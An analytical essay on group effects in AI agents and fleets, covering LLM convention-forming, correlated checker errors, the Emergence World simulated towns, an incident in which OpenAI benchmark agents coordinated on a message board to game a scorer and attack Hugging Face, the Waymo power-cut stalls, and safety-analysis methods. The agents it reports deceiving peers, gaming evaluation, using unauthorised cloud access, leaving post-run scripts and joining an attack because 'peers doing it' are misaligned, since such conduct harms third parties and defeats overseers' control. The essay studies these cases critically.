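Agents that interact repeatedly can settle on shared conventions, which researchers study with the naming game. In the textbook version, two members of a population meet, and one picks a name it knows for an object. If the other knows that name too, both discard all their other names for the object. If not, the other adds it to its list. Even when two names are equally good, the whole population ends up using one of them, and which one varies from run to run. An engineer who tested the members individually would find an even split between the names and could not predict from this that the population would agree on one.

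*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) replaces the players in the textbook game with language models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The researchers compared this version with 10,000 simulated runs of the textbook game in a population of 24. The language models also settled on shared conventions under a range of settings, without being told which to adopt. When the available names were the 26 letters of the alphabet, groups agreed on "A". Agents with no memory of earlier rounds also favoured "A" when the researchers sampled their choices 480 times. In that case the group had turned an individual preference into a convention, and tests of single agents would have indicated the outcome in advance.

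A group can develop harmless conventions, such as one about letters, but it can also develop conventions about who gives orders and what counts as permission, as the July incident shows.

Reports of spontaneous behaviour in groups of agents need checking, because people may be behind it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents appeared to have founded a religion and to be plotting to escape human control. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that people have since admitted to writing some of the most alarming posts. Michael Alexander Riegler, a cybersecurity expert at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, found that in many cases people had sent agents to the site to scam or hack other agents.

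### The same mistake from every copy

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models. Copies of a model share its blind spots, which weakens the common safeguard of having several agents check the same work and going with the majority.

Suppose five checkers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

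- all five are right with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590;
- exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328;
- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.073.

If five checkers are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%. If the five always make the same errors, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than a single checker.

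Real checkers fall between full independence and always giving the same answer. In a simple model, five checkers, each wrong 10% of the time, give one shared answer on a fraction c of questions and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between any two checkers' errors is then c, and the majority is wrong with probability 0.1c + 0.0086(1 − c).

| Correlation c | Majority of five right | Limit with very many checkers |
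|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 97.3% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

A correlation of 0.2 triples the majority's error rate, and no number of extra checkers of the same type can bring it below 2%.

But the correlation alone does not determine how much voting improves accuracy. Suppose five checkers are always right on 80% of questions and, independently of one another, right half the time on the remaining 20%. Each checker is right 90% of the time overall. They often disagree on the hard questions, which might reassure an engineer, but their majority is also right on only half of those questions. The majority is therefore right 90% of the time overall, so the four extra checkers do not improve accuracy. The correlation here is 0.44, for which the simple model would predict an accuracy of about 95%. If each checker were right on only 40% of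 the hard questions, voting would be less accurate than using a single checker.

An engineer can check for this by giving two checkers the same questions and counting how often both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate, independent checkers would both be wrong on 1% of questions and identical ones on 10%. The engineer should also count each type of question separately, since the coin-toss checkers fail together only on hard ones. Shared software can also send a whole fleet into fallback at once, even where no voting is involved, as it did to 22 trains in August 2019.

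### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Most tests of agents last minutes or hours, which gives these effects little time to build up. Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*), built a simulated town where agents can live for weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents had to keep up their energy to survive. They could talk, trade and vote on proposals. They also had tools for punching, stealing and arson, although every agent's rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

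The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures come from the paper. The deception figures include only cases confirmed from records, such as an agent begging for credits and claiming to have none while holding some. The Claude figure excludes 11 more cases that were part of experiments the agents had declared.

| Town | Survivors out of ten | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
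|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The company emphasized that the Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but did commit some in the mixed town, and suggested in its announcement that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The effect looks much smaller in the paper's breakdown, where the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Two of the violations were thefts, and one agent committed all three.

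Three violations are still more than expected if nothing had changed. If the ten agents in the Claude town had been as active and had committed violations at the same rate, they would have committed about 15 instead of none. But this comparison assumes the three acts were independent, and one agent may have committed them all in a single episode. The acts also aren't proof that the agent learned a norm, because its neighbours were stealing and burning down buildings, so it could have been retaliating or short of resources.

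The Claude agents had also broken rules when they were on their own. Their town had the most confirmed deceptions of the five towns, whereas none of the 12 in the mixed town came from a Claude agent. Claude agents in the mixed town therefore committed slightly more crime but had fewer confirmed deceptions than those in the Claude-only town.

The largest change was in the opposite direction. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed one. If every model had broken the rules in the mixed town at the same rate as in its own town, there would have been about 385 violations. The paper's breakdown by agent gives 237, and the announcement gives 352, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown but is also below 385. Agents in the mixed town therefore broke the rules somewhat less overall than their rates in single-model towns would predict. This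 supports the claim that the other agents in a group affect how an agent behaves, but gives little support to the idea that badly behaved agents make others behave worse.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and published figures from one representative run of each. They say the overall character of each town was consistent while the numbers varied, and they make no causal claims about the models. The differences between towns are large enough that they would remain even if the numbers varied a good deal between runs. But a count as small as three violations by one agent could be a result of that variation, and nobody can judge how typical it was without the other runs.

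The announcement ends with a call for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software mathematically proven to block certain actions. The company behind the study sells AI to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the study's conclusions about securing agents. The study did not test this remedy, since all five towns had the same restrictions on their tools.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

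In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR and at Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a place where they could leave messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

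Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to compute the hidden string for any task. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's set-up had no such check, and the agents could have submitted the string and passed. An early agent shared the belief with a newcomer that had a larger budget, and the newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others, much of it aimed at fooling the supposed check. Messages were probably not the only reason so many agents held this belief. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal model, so many of them would have been likely to misread the paper in the same way.

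Within days, the agents developed an organisation that nobody had given them. They began each message with "zz", which put it at the top of the listing. One agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. Hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own, and this time the idea spread. The newcomer with the large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks but would inform the rest.

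The agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work, and these became a system of permission. One agent had gained access to a cloud service that it had no authority to use. It noted in its written reasoning that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the service. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. The same convention sometimes restrained the agents. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first complied. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

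About 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a working method, and within hours over 90% were. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This record is unusually rich, but it has serious gaps. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published text, though Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. Similar message boards had existed in training since May, but the investigation did not cover them. The investigators had six days on site and roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading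 to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The checker may therefore share the faults of what it checks. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it misled them. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get.

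### Group effects or single-agent faults multiplied

A sceptic could accept the facts of the incident and still argue that being in a group explains little of the agents' behaviour. Most of the agents that found the message board were already looking for a way to cheat, usually because they had been set an impossible task by mistake. The 1,200 are therefore a selection of misbehaving agents from a much larger number. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases. On this view, the fault lies in the individual agent and 1,200 copies of it do more harm than one, so developers should fix the agent.

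Some of the other evidence fits that view well. The ten GPT-5-mini agents died out within a week because they did not do what they needed to survive, which looks like one failure repeated ten times. The Llama groups that settled on "A" were following a preference their members already had. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that tests of single agents cannot predict group hazards such as collusion and cascading failures. That is too strong as a general rule, because testing one agent can reveal a flaw that all its copies share.

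But the number of agents does not explain everything that happened in July. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer handled that answer. Several agents left scripts that would send details of the scoring process to the board after their runs ended, when only other agents could use the information. Agents working separately would have learned nothing from doing this, however many there were. Wijk and colleagues judge that a lone agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a very long time, would probably not have reached several of the group's other milestones. They did not test this experimentally, and they add that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

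The group therefore extended what its members could do, but it is less certain whether it also changed what they were willing to do. The remark about peers suggests that it did. However, when the investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, it labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. Some agents may therefore have been willing to attack Hugging Face alone and needed only the method from the board.

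Comparing agents with and without a message board would help, provided the model, tasks and total computing budget were the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes a chart of this type, adapted from Anthropic's experiments. It compares the vulnerabilities found by a coordinated swarm with those found by independent agents that each searched a different section of code, at given levels of spending. One line counts only the swarm's finds in those same sections, so the swarm gains no advantage from searching elsewhere. This is a fair test of the agents' ability, but it does not measure their willingness.

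Testing willingness would require a third set of agents that worked alone and received the board's technical content as an anonymous document, with no sign of other agents. If they attacked as often as the agents on the live board, the information would be enough to explain the attack, and the sceptic would be right about the agents' dispositions. If they mostly held back, the presence of peers would have made the difference, and no test of an isolated agent would have revealed the danger.

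Each condition would also need many separate groups, because agents that read the same board influence one another and so are not independent observations. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions to join were 0.2, a sample of 1,200 agents would estimate the underlying rate of joining about as precisely as a sample of five independent agents (1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.2) ≈ 5).

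## What disturbances do to learned components and their fallbacks

Copies of one component can also fail together because conditions change for all of them at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark while hundreds of driverless taxis were on the road. Waymo, which runs the taxis, had designed them all to deal with dark traffic lights. Many still stopped in the road and waited for instructions, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

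### From a dark signal to a stopped car

A driverless car must turn camera images into a reading such as "the light is green" before it can decide what to do. A learned component usually does this by scoring each possible reading. An unlit traffic light is hard to identify because it can look like a working one that is washed out by glare or partly hidden by a lorry.

If the wrong reading scores far higher than the alternatives, the error directly affects the decision, and the car may cross against a red light that it has classified as dead. If the scores are close, the system can detect the uncertainty and enter a fallback, a simpler or safer mode for when its normal one is no longer reliable. This type of fallback depends on the component's estimate of its own uncertainty, so it does not protect against a confident mistake.

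Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but may first request a "confirmation check". Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that these requests go to a remote assistance agent and that the car waits until someone answers. The answer usually comes quickly. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and acknowledged after the power cut that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

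This design is sensible for one car on an ordinary evening, because a short wait at a junction does little harm compared with driving into crossing traffic.

### Data drift and concept drift

Engineers have two terms for changes that make a learned component less reliable after training. Both appear in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full.

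Data drift means the inputs in operation no longer follow the distribution of the training data, and performance falls as a result. For example, a factory might replace a sensor with a variant that has a different bias voltage, so the same scene produces different readings.

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct output. Suppose a model uses a worker's measured distance from a machine to classify whether the worker is safe. If someone speeds up the machine, a distance that used to be safe may now be dangerous, because a machine moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop with the same brakes.

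The technical report's definition of concept drift also includes a change in the distribution of the inputs, but in its example the inputs stay the same. The example is the more useful warning because a runtime monitor that compares incoming data with the training data could detect the new sensor but would detect nothing wrong in the case of the faster machine.

The San Francisco power cut was a simple case of data drift, because dark traffic signals had been rare and suddenly became common. If a car passes 100 signals an hour and requests confirmation at one dark signal in ten, it sends almost no requests on a normal day but nine an hour when 90 of the 100 are dark. The component has not become less accurate, just as the obstacle detector is no less accurate in a city, where it fails more often per hour than in the countryside.

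### How outputs change later inputs

A component's outputs can also affect its later inputs, which creates a feedback loop. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system that earns a reward for detecting people. It can score highly by following the same people, and so miss a critical event elsewhere. Its detection rate would still look excellent, because its movements determined what it recorded.

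Training data can create another loop. Suppose a company retrains its cars on their own recordings, starting with 100,000 scenes, of which 1,000 are foggy. If the cars always park in fog and record another 900,000 scenes, all clear, the share of foggy scenes falls from 1% to 0.1%. Training usually minimises the average error over all scenes, so mistakes in fog now count for a tenth as much. If the retrained cars are less certain in fog, they will park more readily and record even less of it. The company can break the loop by giving rare scenes extra weight, or by testing on a fixed set of them after each update.

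Traffic creates a much faster feedback loop. A stopped car lengthens the queue behind it, and other cars then encounter blocked lanes and drivers swerving around the stopped car. In its filing, Waymo listed congestion, erratic driving by other people and yielding behind a stationary vehicle among the reasons its cars stopped during the power cut. Some of those vehicles may have been other Waymos.

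### Why a fallback can be safe for one car and hazardous for many

Suppose 800 cars each stop for two minutes once in every ten hours of driving. If the stops are independent, fewer than three cars are stationary at any moment on average, and the chance of finding 100 stationary together is practically zero. A safety analyst could then reasonably conclude that traffic will flow around them. During a power cut, however, the stops are no longer independent, because the same event can cause every car in the area to stop.

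The cars then have to share road space, recovery crews and remote operators' attention, all of which an analysis of a single car assumes are available. Drivers can avoid a blocked junction by using the next street, unless another car has stopped there.

A shortage of operators can develop quickly. In an invented example, a fleet of 800 cars normally sends one request per car per hour, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. One operator can answer 120 requests an hour, so ten can answer 1,200. The fleet's 800 requests normally use two thirds of that capacity, and an increase of more than 50% would exceed it.

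Now the lights go out, and each moving car sends ten requests an hour instead of one. The fleet starts sending 8,000 requests an hour to operators who can answer 1,200, so the backlog initially grows by 6,800 an hour. Growth slows because waiting cars send no more requests. After about five minutes, half the fleet is waiting. The backlog settles when 680 cars are waiting and 120 are moving, because those 120 send only as many requests as the operators can answer. A typical car then drives for six minutes between stops and waits 34 minutes for an answer at each one.

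The company could add operators, reduce the number of requests or take cars off the road:

| Situation during the power cut | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 10 requests an hour each, 10 operators | 120 | 680 | 34 minutes |
| Twice as many operators | 240 | 560 | 14 minutes |
| Half as many requests per car | 240 | 560 | 28 minutes |
| Half as many cars | 120 | 280 | 14 minutes |
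| All three changes | about 380 | about 20 | about half a minute |

Each change alone leaves hundreds of cars stationary, but together they bring demand below capacity and the backlog disappears. Achieving this with operators alone would require more than sixty of them. The example leaves out feedback through traffic, which would make the problem worse because each waiting car can hold up others that don't need an operator.

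### The evening of 20 December

In its filing, Waymo reported that some signals were out as early as noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began returning cars to its depot, because its own facilities had lost power. Confirmation requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

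The company did not explain why the requests surged hours after the first signals failed. Dead signals may have been harder to recognise at dusk, as the sun set shortly before 5 pm that day, or traffic may have been heavier.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were there.

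Waymo cautioned that not all of the stops happened at dark signals. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stop had happened at one, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stationary for at least 53 hours in total. The total could be much higher, but Waymo did not release the durations.

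City records give a rough measure of how much worse the service performed under these conditions. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, counts 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This sevenfold increase reflects the whole service, including its operators and the traffic around it, so it doesn't show how often the cars misread a signal. People may also have been more willing to report a stopped car during an emergency, although city staff were too busy to record everything they saw.

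### Blocked ambulances and busy phone lines

Some stopped Waymos seriously obstructed emergency services. An ambulance crew set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. At 5:32 and 5:37, the city had messaged the company to keep its cars out of the area, but at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get the car moved. Stopped Waymos also blocked public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, and delayed one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

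The hotline was supposed to help when remote assistance could not move a car, but the same event overloaded both. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, 911 emergency calls were about 40% above average. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes how the mayor himself sent Waymo the locations of stopped cars in five text messages over three hours.

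The city's account also casts doubt on parts of Waymo's timeline. Firefighters had to move a Waymo at the substation fire, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 pm, long before the surge in requests. Reports from the public peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, but suspending new rides does not move cars that have already stopped. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city documented at least four.

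The hotline had also been a problem during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The mayor had to send a text message then too. Waymo could therefore have foreseen that emergency services might be unable to reach it, even if it had not foreseen a power cut of this size.

### Stopping compared with guessing

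Waymo defends the waiting as a way to avoid entering a junction when it is unsafe. This argument is strong when applied to a single car, because a collision at a junction can kill people, while a short stop usually just delays them. The city also did not mention any collision involving a Waymo that day in its filing.

But stopping moved some of the risk to people who were nowhere near the junction, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. Crash statistics do not include this kind of harm, so a delayed ambulance would not change Waymo's figure, given to KQED, that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, makes a similar point in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026).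 He accepts that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh the burdens they place on other road users, but wants people to recognise those burdens.

Comparing the risks properly requires knowing how often a remote agent stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing. Waymo does not give this figure in its filing, and it acknowledges that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed remote help at all. Removing the checks would be dangerous if agents often told the cars to hold back, but if they almost always told the cars to go ahead, the checks prevented few accidents and caused a great deal of waiting.

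Instead of having cars stop or guess, the company could have told them to park at the side of the road before they reached a dark junction, or withdrawn them sooner. Waymo eventually did both, but it didn't suspend the service until almost an hour after the requests surged. In the invented example, the backlog comes close to its maximum within 20 minutes. Koopman described the event to Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, which seems right. Caution at a single junction is defensible, but it does not justify keeping hundreds of cars in service when nobody can answer their requests.

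### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can intervene earlier. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there more context for what they see, so they send fewer requests. This suggests that cars sent at least some of the December requests because they lacked information that the company could have given them directly.

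Every car in a region relies on the same regional marker, so if someone drew its boundary wrongly, or left it in place after the power returned, cars could misjudge working signals in the same way at the same time. Identical AI checkers pose a similar problem because their errors are correlated. The risk from the marker depends largely on whether a car can override it when its own cameras show a working light.

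Waymo has been less open about its staffing. KQED reported that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 were on duty and took 30 seconds per request, as in the invented example, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Ten requests from each of the 829 cars in the affected area would use nearly all of that capacity, leaving almost none for other cities. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added. They also would not commit to feeding the city's messages about areas to avoid directly into the cars' software. From July 2026, a California law required operators to answer emergency services within 30 seconds.

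### Later events in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause, so it was unclear whether the cars had entered a fallback or lost the ability to drive. Some stopped on elevated roads, and according to Gioino (2026) passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis. Stopping in lane on a fast road can be dangerous even when only one car does it.

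San Francisco had a smaller incident on 4 July. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes how crowds and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymos for so long that some ran out of battery power. Those cars could not drive away when the road cleared, so a temporary obstruction became one that needed a tow truck. To prevent this, the cars would have had to avoid the area or leave while they still had enough charge.

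Waymo's cars have made opposite errors in floods, driving into water and stopping where they block traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. During heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, cars stopped and blocked junctions. The update may have made them more cautious, but Engadget does not establish a connection, and the depth of the water may have differed.

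Waymo paused its San Francisco service at around 11 am that day. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to the incident registry The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo responded much earlier than in the power cut, when it had waited for the requests to pile up. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city.

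## Finding interaction hazards before a system is built

Waymo discovered during a power cut that its cars could block a city's streets while waiting as designed. Engineers would rather find such hazards before a system is built, when changes are cheap. They have several methods for doing so, which are compared here using a hypothetical warehouse.

Forty robots carry shelves of goods around the warehouse. A shared route planner, which uses a neural network trained on records of past journeys, assigns each robot a route and a waiting place. Each robot also has its own simple controller, which stops it for people and makes it give way to other robots by pulling into the waiting place and staying there until the aisle is clear.

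The space in front of one emergency exit is three metres wide and always empty, because fire rules forbid storing goods there. The network has learned that robots lose little time if they give way there. A waiting robot takes up 0.9 metres of the width and leaves 2.1 metres for people, so an engineer who tests one robot will find nothing wrong. Three waiting robots leave only 0.3 metres. If the fire alarm sounds while three are waiting, people fill the aisle and the robots stay where they are, because their controllers will not drive towards people. The people and robots then block each other and the people cannot get out, even though every robot is yielding correctly.

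### Starting from component failures

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through the parts one at a time, listing the ways each can fail and what each failure would do to the system. The analyst scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which applies safety engineering methods to machine learning, explains that multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. A worn brake with scores of 8, 3 and 2 gets 48, and a dirty sensor with scores of 9, 4 and 3 gets 108, so the engineers deal with the sensor first. The table would also include a robot that fails to give way, but not one that gives way as designed, because that robot has no failure mode.

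Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and traces it back through its causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND if the event needs all of them and with OR if any one is enough. The smallest combinations of basic events that produce the unwanted event are its minimum cut sets. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile.

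An analyst who considers only breakdowns will find that three robots have to be broken down in the exit space at the same time to block the exit. Suppose each of the 40 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken down there at any given moment. There are 9,880 possible groups of three, so if breakdowns are independent, the chance of a blocked exit is about 9,880 × (1/10,000)³, or one in a hundred million, which most engineers would consider too low to investigate further.

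A fault tree can include "three robots waiting normally" as a basic event, but an analyst won't think of it by asking what could break.

### STPA on the warehouse

STPA, which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens because something failed to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a part broke.

The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the warehouse, the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the exit has less than one metre of clear width while anyone is in the building. This definition of the hazard describes a state of the whole system and does not mention a fault.

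The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, and what information comes back.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | Route planner | Number of robots in service, closed areas | Orders per hour, robot faults |
| Route planner | Robots | Routes, waiting places | Each robot's position and speed |
| Robot's own controller | Motors and brakes | Drive, stop | Distance to people, robots and shelves |
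| Fire alarm panel | Workers | Signal to leave | Smoke detectors, alarm buttons |

The drawing already shows two gaps. The alarm panel is not connected to the planner, and no controller receives the clear width of the exit.

In the third step, the analyst looks for ways each command could be unsafe. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists the four standard types, and the warehouse has an example of each.

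| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command is hazardous | The planner does not order robots out of the exit space when the alarm sounds |
| Giving the command is hazardous | The planner sends a robot to wait in the exit space when two others are there or on their way |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner orders the robots out after people have filled the aisle |
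| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The planner stops keeping robots out of the exit space when someone silences the alarm, although people are still inside |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. In the case of the third robot sent to the exit space, the network's training favoured short journeys, and the space was free in all the records. The planner also handles one request at a time and counts only the robots that have already arrived, so it can send three robots to the space within a few seconds because the space looks empty each time.

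This scenario leads to the design requirement that a robot may enter the exit space only after reserving a free place beyond it, and that only one robot at a time may hold a reservation. Drivers follow a similar rule at a box junction. If the robot then stops for a person or breaks down, 2.1 metres remain clear. Ordinary code outside the network should enforce the rule, because retraining the network to avoid the space would not guarantee that robots obey it. Qi and colleagues count writing such requirements as a separate fifth step.

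STPA does not estimate likelihood, so an engineer who identifies a hundred unsafe control actions needs another way to decide which matter most.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

Hollnagel's view that people keep complex systems working by varying what they do is the basis of his Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). *Introduction to FRAM* describes outcomes as a kind of resonance that arises from the variability of everyday performance. The analyst models the system as functions, which are the things that people or machines do, and describes each by up to six aspects. Fassam, in *The investigator's toolkit*, a blog post for the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, names these as inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and time. For a robot giving way in the warehouse, they might be:

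| Aspect | Giving way |
|---|---|
| Input | Another robot approaches in a narrow aisle |
| Output | The aisle is clear |
| Precondition | A free waiting place is within reach |
| Resource | Floor space and battery charge |
| Control | The right-of-way rule and the planner's choice of waiting place |
| Time | How long the other robot takes to pass |

One function's output can be the input, precondition or any other aspect of the next, and variation spreads through these links. The analyst describes how much each function normally varies, looks for variations that could reinforce one another, and recommends ways to damp them.

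Suppose on a normal afternoon the planner sends one robot a minute to the exit space and each waits 12 seconds, so the average number there is 0.2. In a busy hour, robots arrive twice as often. When the passing robots carry heavy loads, each wait is twice as long. When staff restocking the shelves leave a pallet in the next waiting place, the planner sends twice as many robots to the exit instead. If robots arrive at random and the average number there is m, the fraction of time with three or more present is 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2).

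| Conditions | Average number of robots | Time with the exit blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal afternoon | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Any one variation | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.8 | 4.7% |
| All three | 1.6 | 22% |

Any one variation alone blocks the exit less than 1% of the time, but together they block it more than 20% of the time. Even the figure for a normal afternoon is more than 100,000 times the fault tree's estimate for breakdowns. FRAM helps the analyst identify the functions whose variation is worth calculating, although it does not require the calculation.

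The STPA analysis had already identified the danger of a third robot. The FRAM analysis also accounts for the pallet, which no controller in the diagram ordered, and shows when the danger is greatest. The warehouse could reduce the danger by restocking outside busy hours. An analyst should also apply FRAM to the reservation rule, because robots that cannot get a reservation will wait in the aisle, and people need the aisle to reach the exit.

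*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies FRAM to a company's internal use of an AI coding agent. The analysis examines variation in four functions, including the developer's use of the agent and the agent's changes to the code. It treats two others, which represent organisational and infrastructure conditions, as stable during a single coding task. It then considers what happens when several functions are at the acceptable end of their range at once. Assuming stability is reasonable for one task, but it could hide slower changes, such as reviewers coming to trust the agent more.

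Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, advises against using FRAM without knowing its theory and recommends having practical experience. The results therefore probably depend heavily on the analyst.

### STPA for learned components

Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with learned components, most often road vehicles. Nearly all modelled the system only in operation. According to the survey's table, just two also modelled its development, although a learned component's faults often originate in its data or training.

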